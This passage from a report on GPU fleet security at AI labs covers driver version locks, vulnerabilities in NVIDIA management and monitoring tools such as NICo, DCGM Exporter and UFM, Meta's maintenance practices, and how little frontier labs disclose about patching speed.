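The version lock was reasonable at the time because 1.17.6 and 1.17.7 both had CVE-2025-23266. But version 1.17.8 fixed both the bug and the security flaw, and a lab that forgot to remove its lock would have missed both fixes. Every lock should have an owner and a review date.

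### Management tools as targets

Software that installs updates can change every host, so an attacker may gain more by compromising it than by exploiting a flaw in the driver. On September 22, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller (NICo), which manages physical servers in large data centers. The worst, CVE-2026-65113, scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the software contained hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys built into the program. Anyone who extracts a credential from one copy may be able to use it on others.

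Other flaws in the same bulletin include missing authentication for an important function, a way to run operating system commands, and faulty certificate checks. They affect versions up to 1.9, and NVIDIA fixed them in 2.0.

According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, the tool supplies the operating system images that servers boot from and manages their firmware and the passwords of their management controllers. It also enforces network isolation between customers and cleans machines between customers. It stays connected to the console of every host it manages, and staff use that console to approve a new module-signing key. An attacker with full control of NICo could therefore get around several of the defenses that protect the driver. The published description of CVE-2026-65113 doesn't establish that the flaw gives an attacker full control.

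Even in a locked-down cluster, a compromised job might be able to connect to NICo. The lab should put management tools on a separate network that jobs can't reach and include them in its regular updates. This flaw is more urgent than most driver flaws because it has a score of 9.8 and an attacker can exploit it without a GPU job.

Monitoring software has had vulnerabilities too. DCGM Exporter, which the GPU Operator installs by default, publishes measurements such as temperature and memory use. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-47483, lets anyone who can reach its debugging pages crash it by overloading it. NVIDIA published the bulletin on July 28, 2026, with a severity score of 8.2, and *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) made the flaw widely known in October.

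The security company Lava, which found the flaw, scanned the internet between March and May and found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter without a password. The servers reported over 12,000 GPUs, including H100s and B300s. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging pages. Lava first assumed that the owners had misconfigured them, then found the same behavior in NVIDIA's unmodified container.

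This kind of crash doesn't expose weights, but it can hide faults or unusual activity while an attacker does something else. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists exporter versions up to 4.8.2 as affected. Operator 26.7.0 includes 4.8.3, so a lab that updates its driver but keeps an older Operator could still have the flaw.

NVIDIA's UFM Enterprise, which manages InfiniBand networks, had a flaw similar to NICo's. It contained a hard-coded cryptographic key that could disclose information and give an attacker higher privileges, according to *CVE-2026-24166* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity. A lab that follows only the display driver bulletins would miss all three flaws.

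### What large operators have published

Cloud providers publish which driver versions they offer but say much less about how they install them across their own fleets. Their defaults can be old. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, most GPU nodes in its Kubernetes service default to driver 535.161.07, which predates the October 2025 security fixes, though customers can choose a newer one.

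*Maintaining large-scale AI capacity at Meta* (Vigraham and Leonhardi, 2024) describes how Meta updates its clusters using "maintenance trains". Meta takes a small group of servers out of service, applies all their pending updates, returns them to service and moves on to the next group, while the rest of the cluster stays available. Vigraham and Leonhardi also stress that one slow or faulty host can damage a job that runs across many hosts, which is why Meta tests hosts before returning them to service.

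Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware updates and other work by operators. The GPUs still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. With nearly one planned stop a day, operators would have had plenty of opportunities to install an urgent fix in that cluster. Meta has since built much larger clusters, and these figures may not apply to them.

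Frontier labs otherwise disclose very little. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI do not routinely publish which driver releases they run, how long an update takes to reach every node, or how often one fails. An outsider can't tell whether a lab fixed CVE-2026-24187 in a week or is still exposed to it. Labs have a good reason to withhold current version numbers, because publishing them would help attackers choose an exploit. But labs could report, after a delay of several months, how long it typically takes them to install a fix on 95 percent of nodes once NVIDIA releases it, without revealing what any machine runs today.
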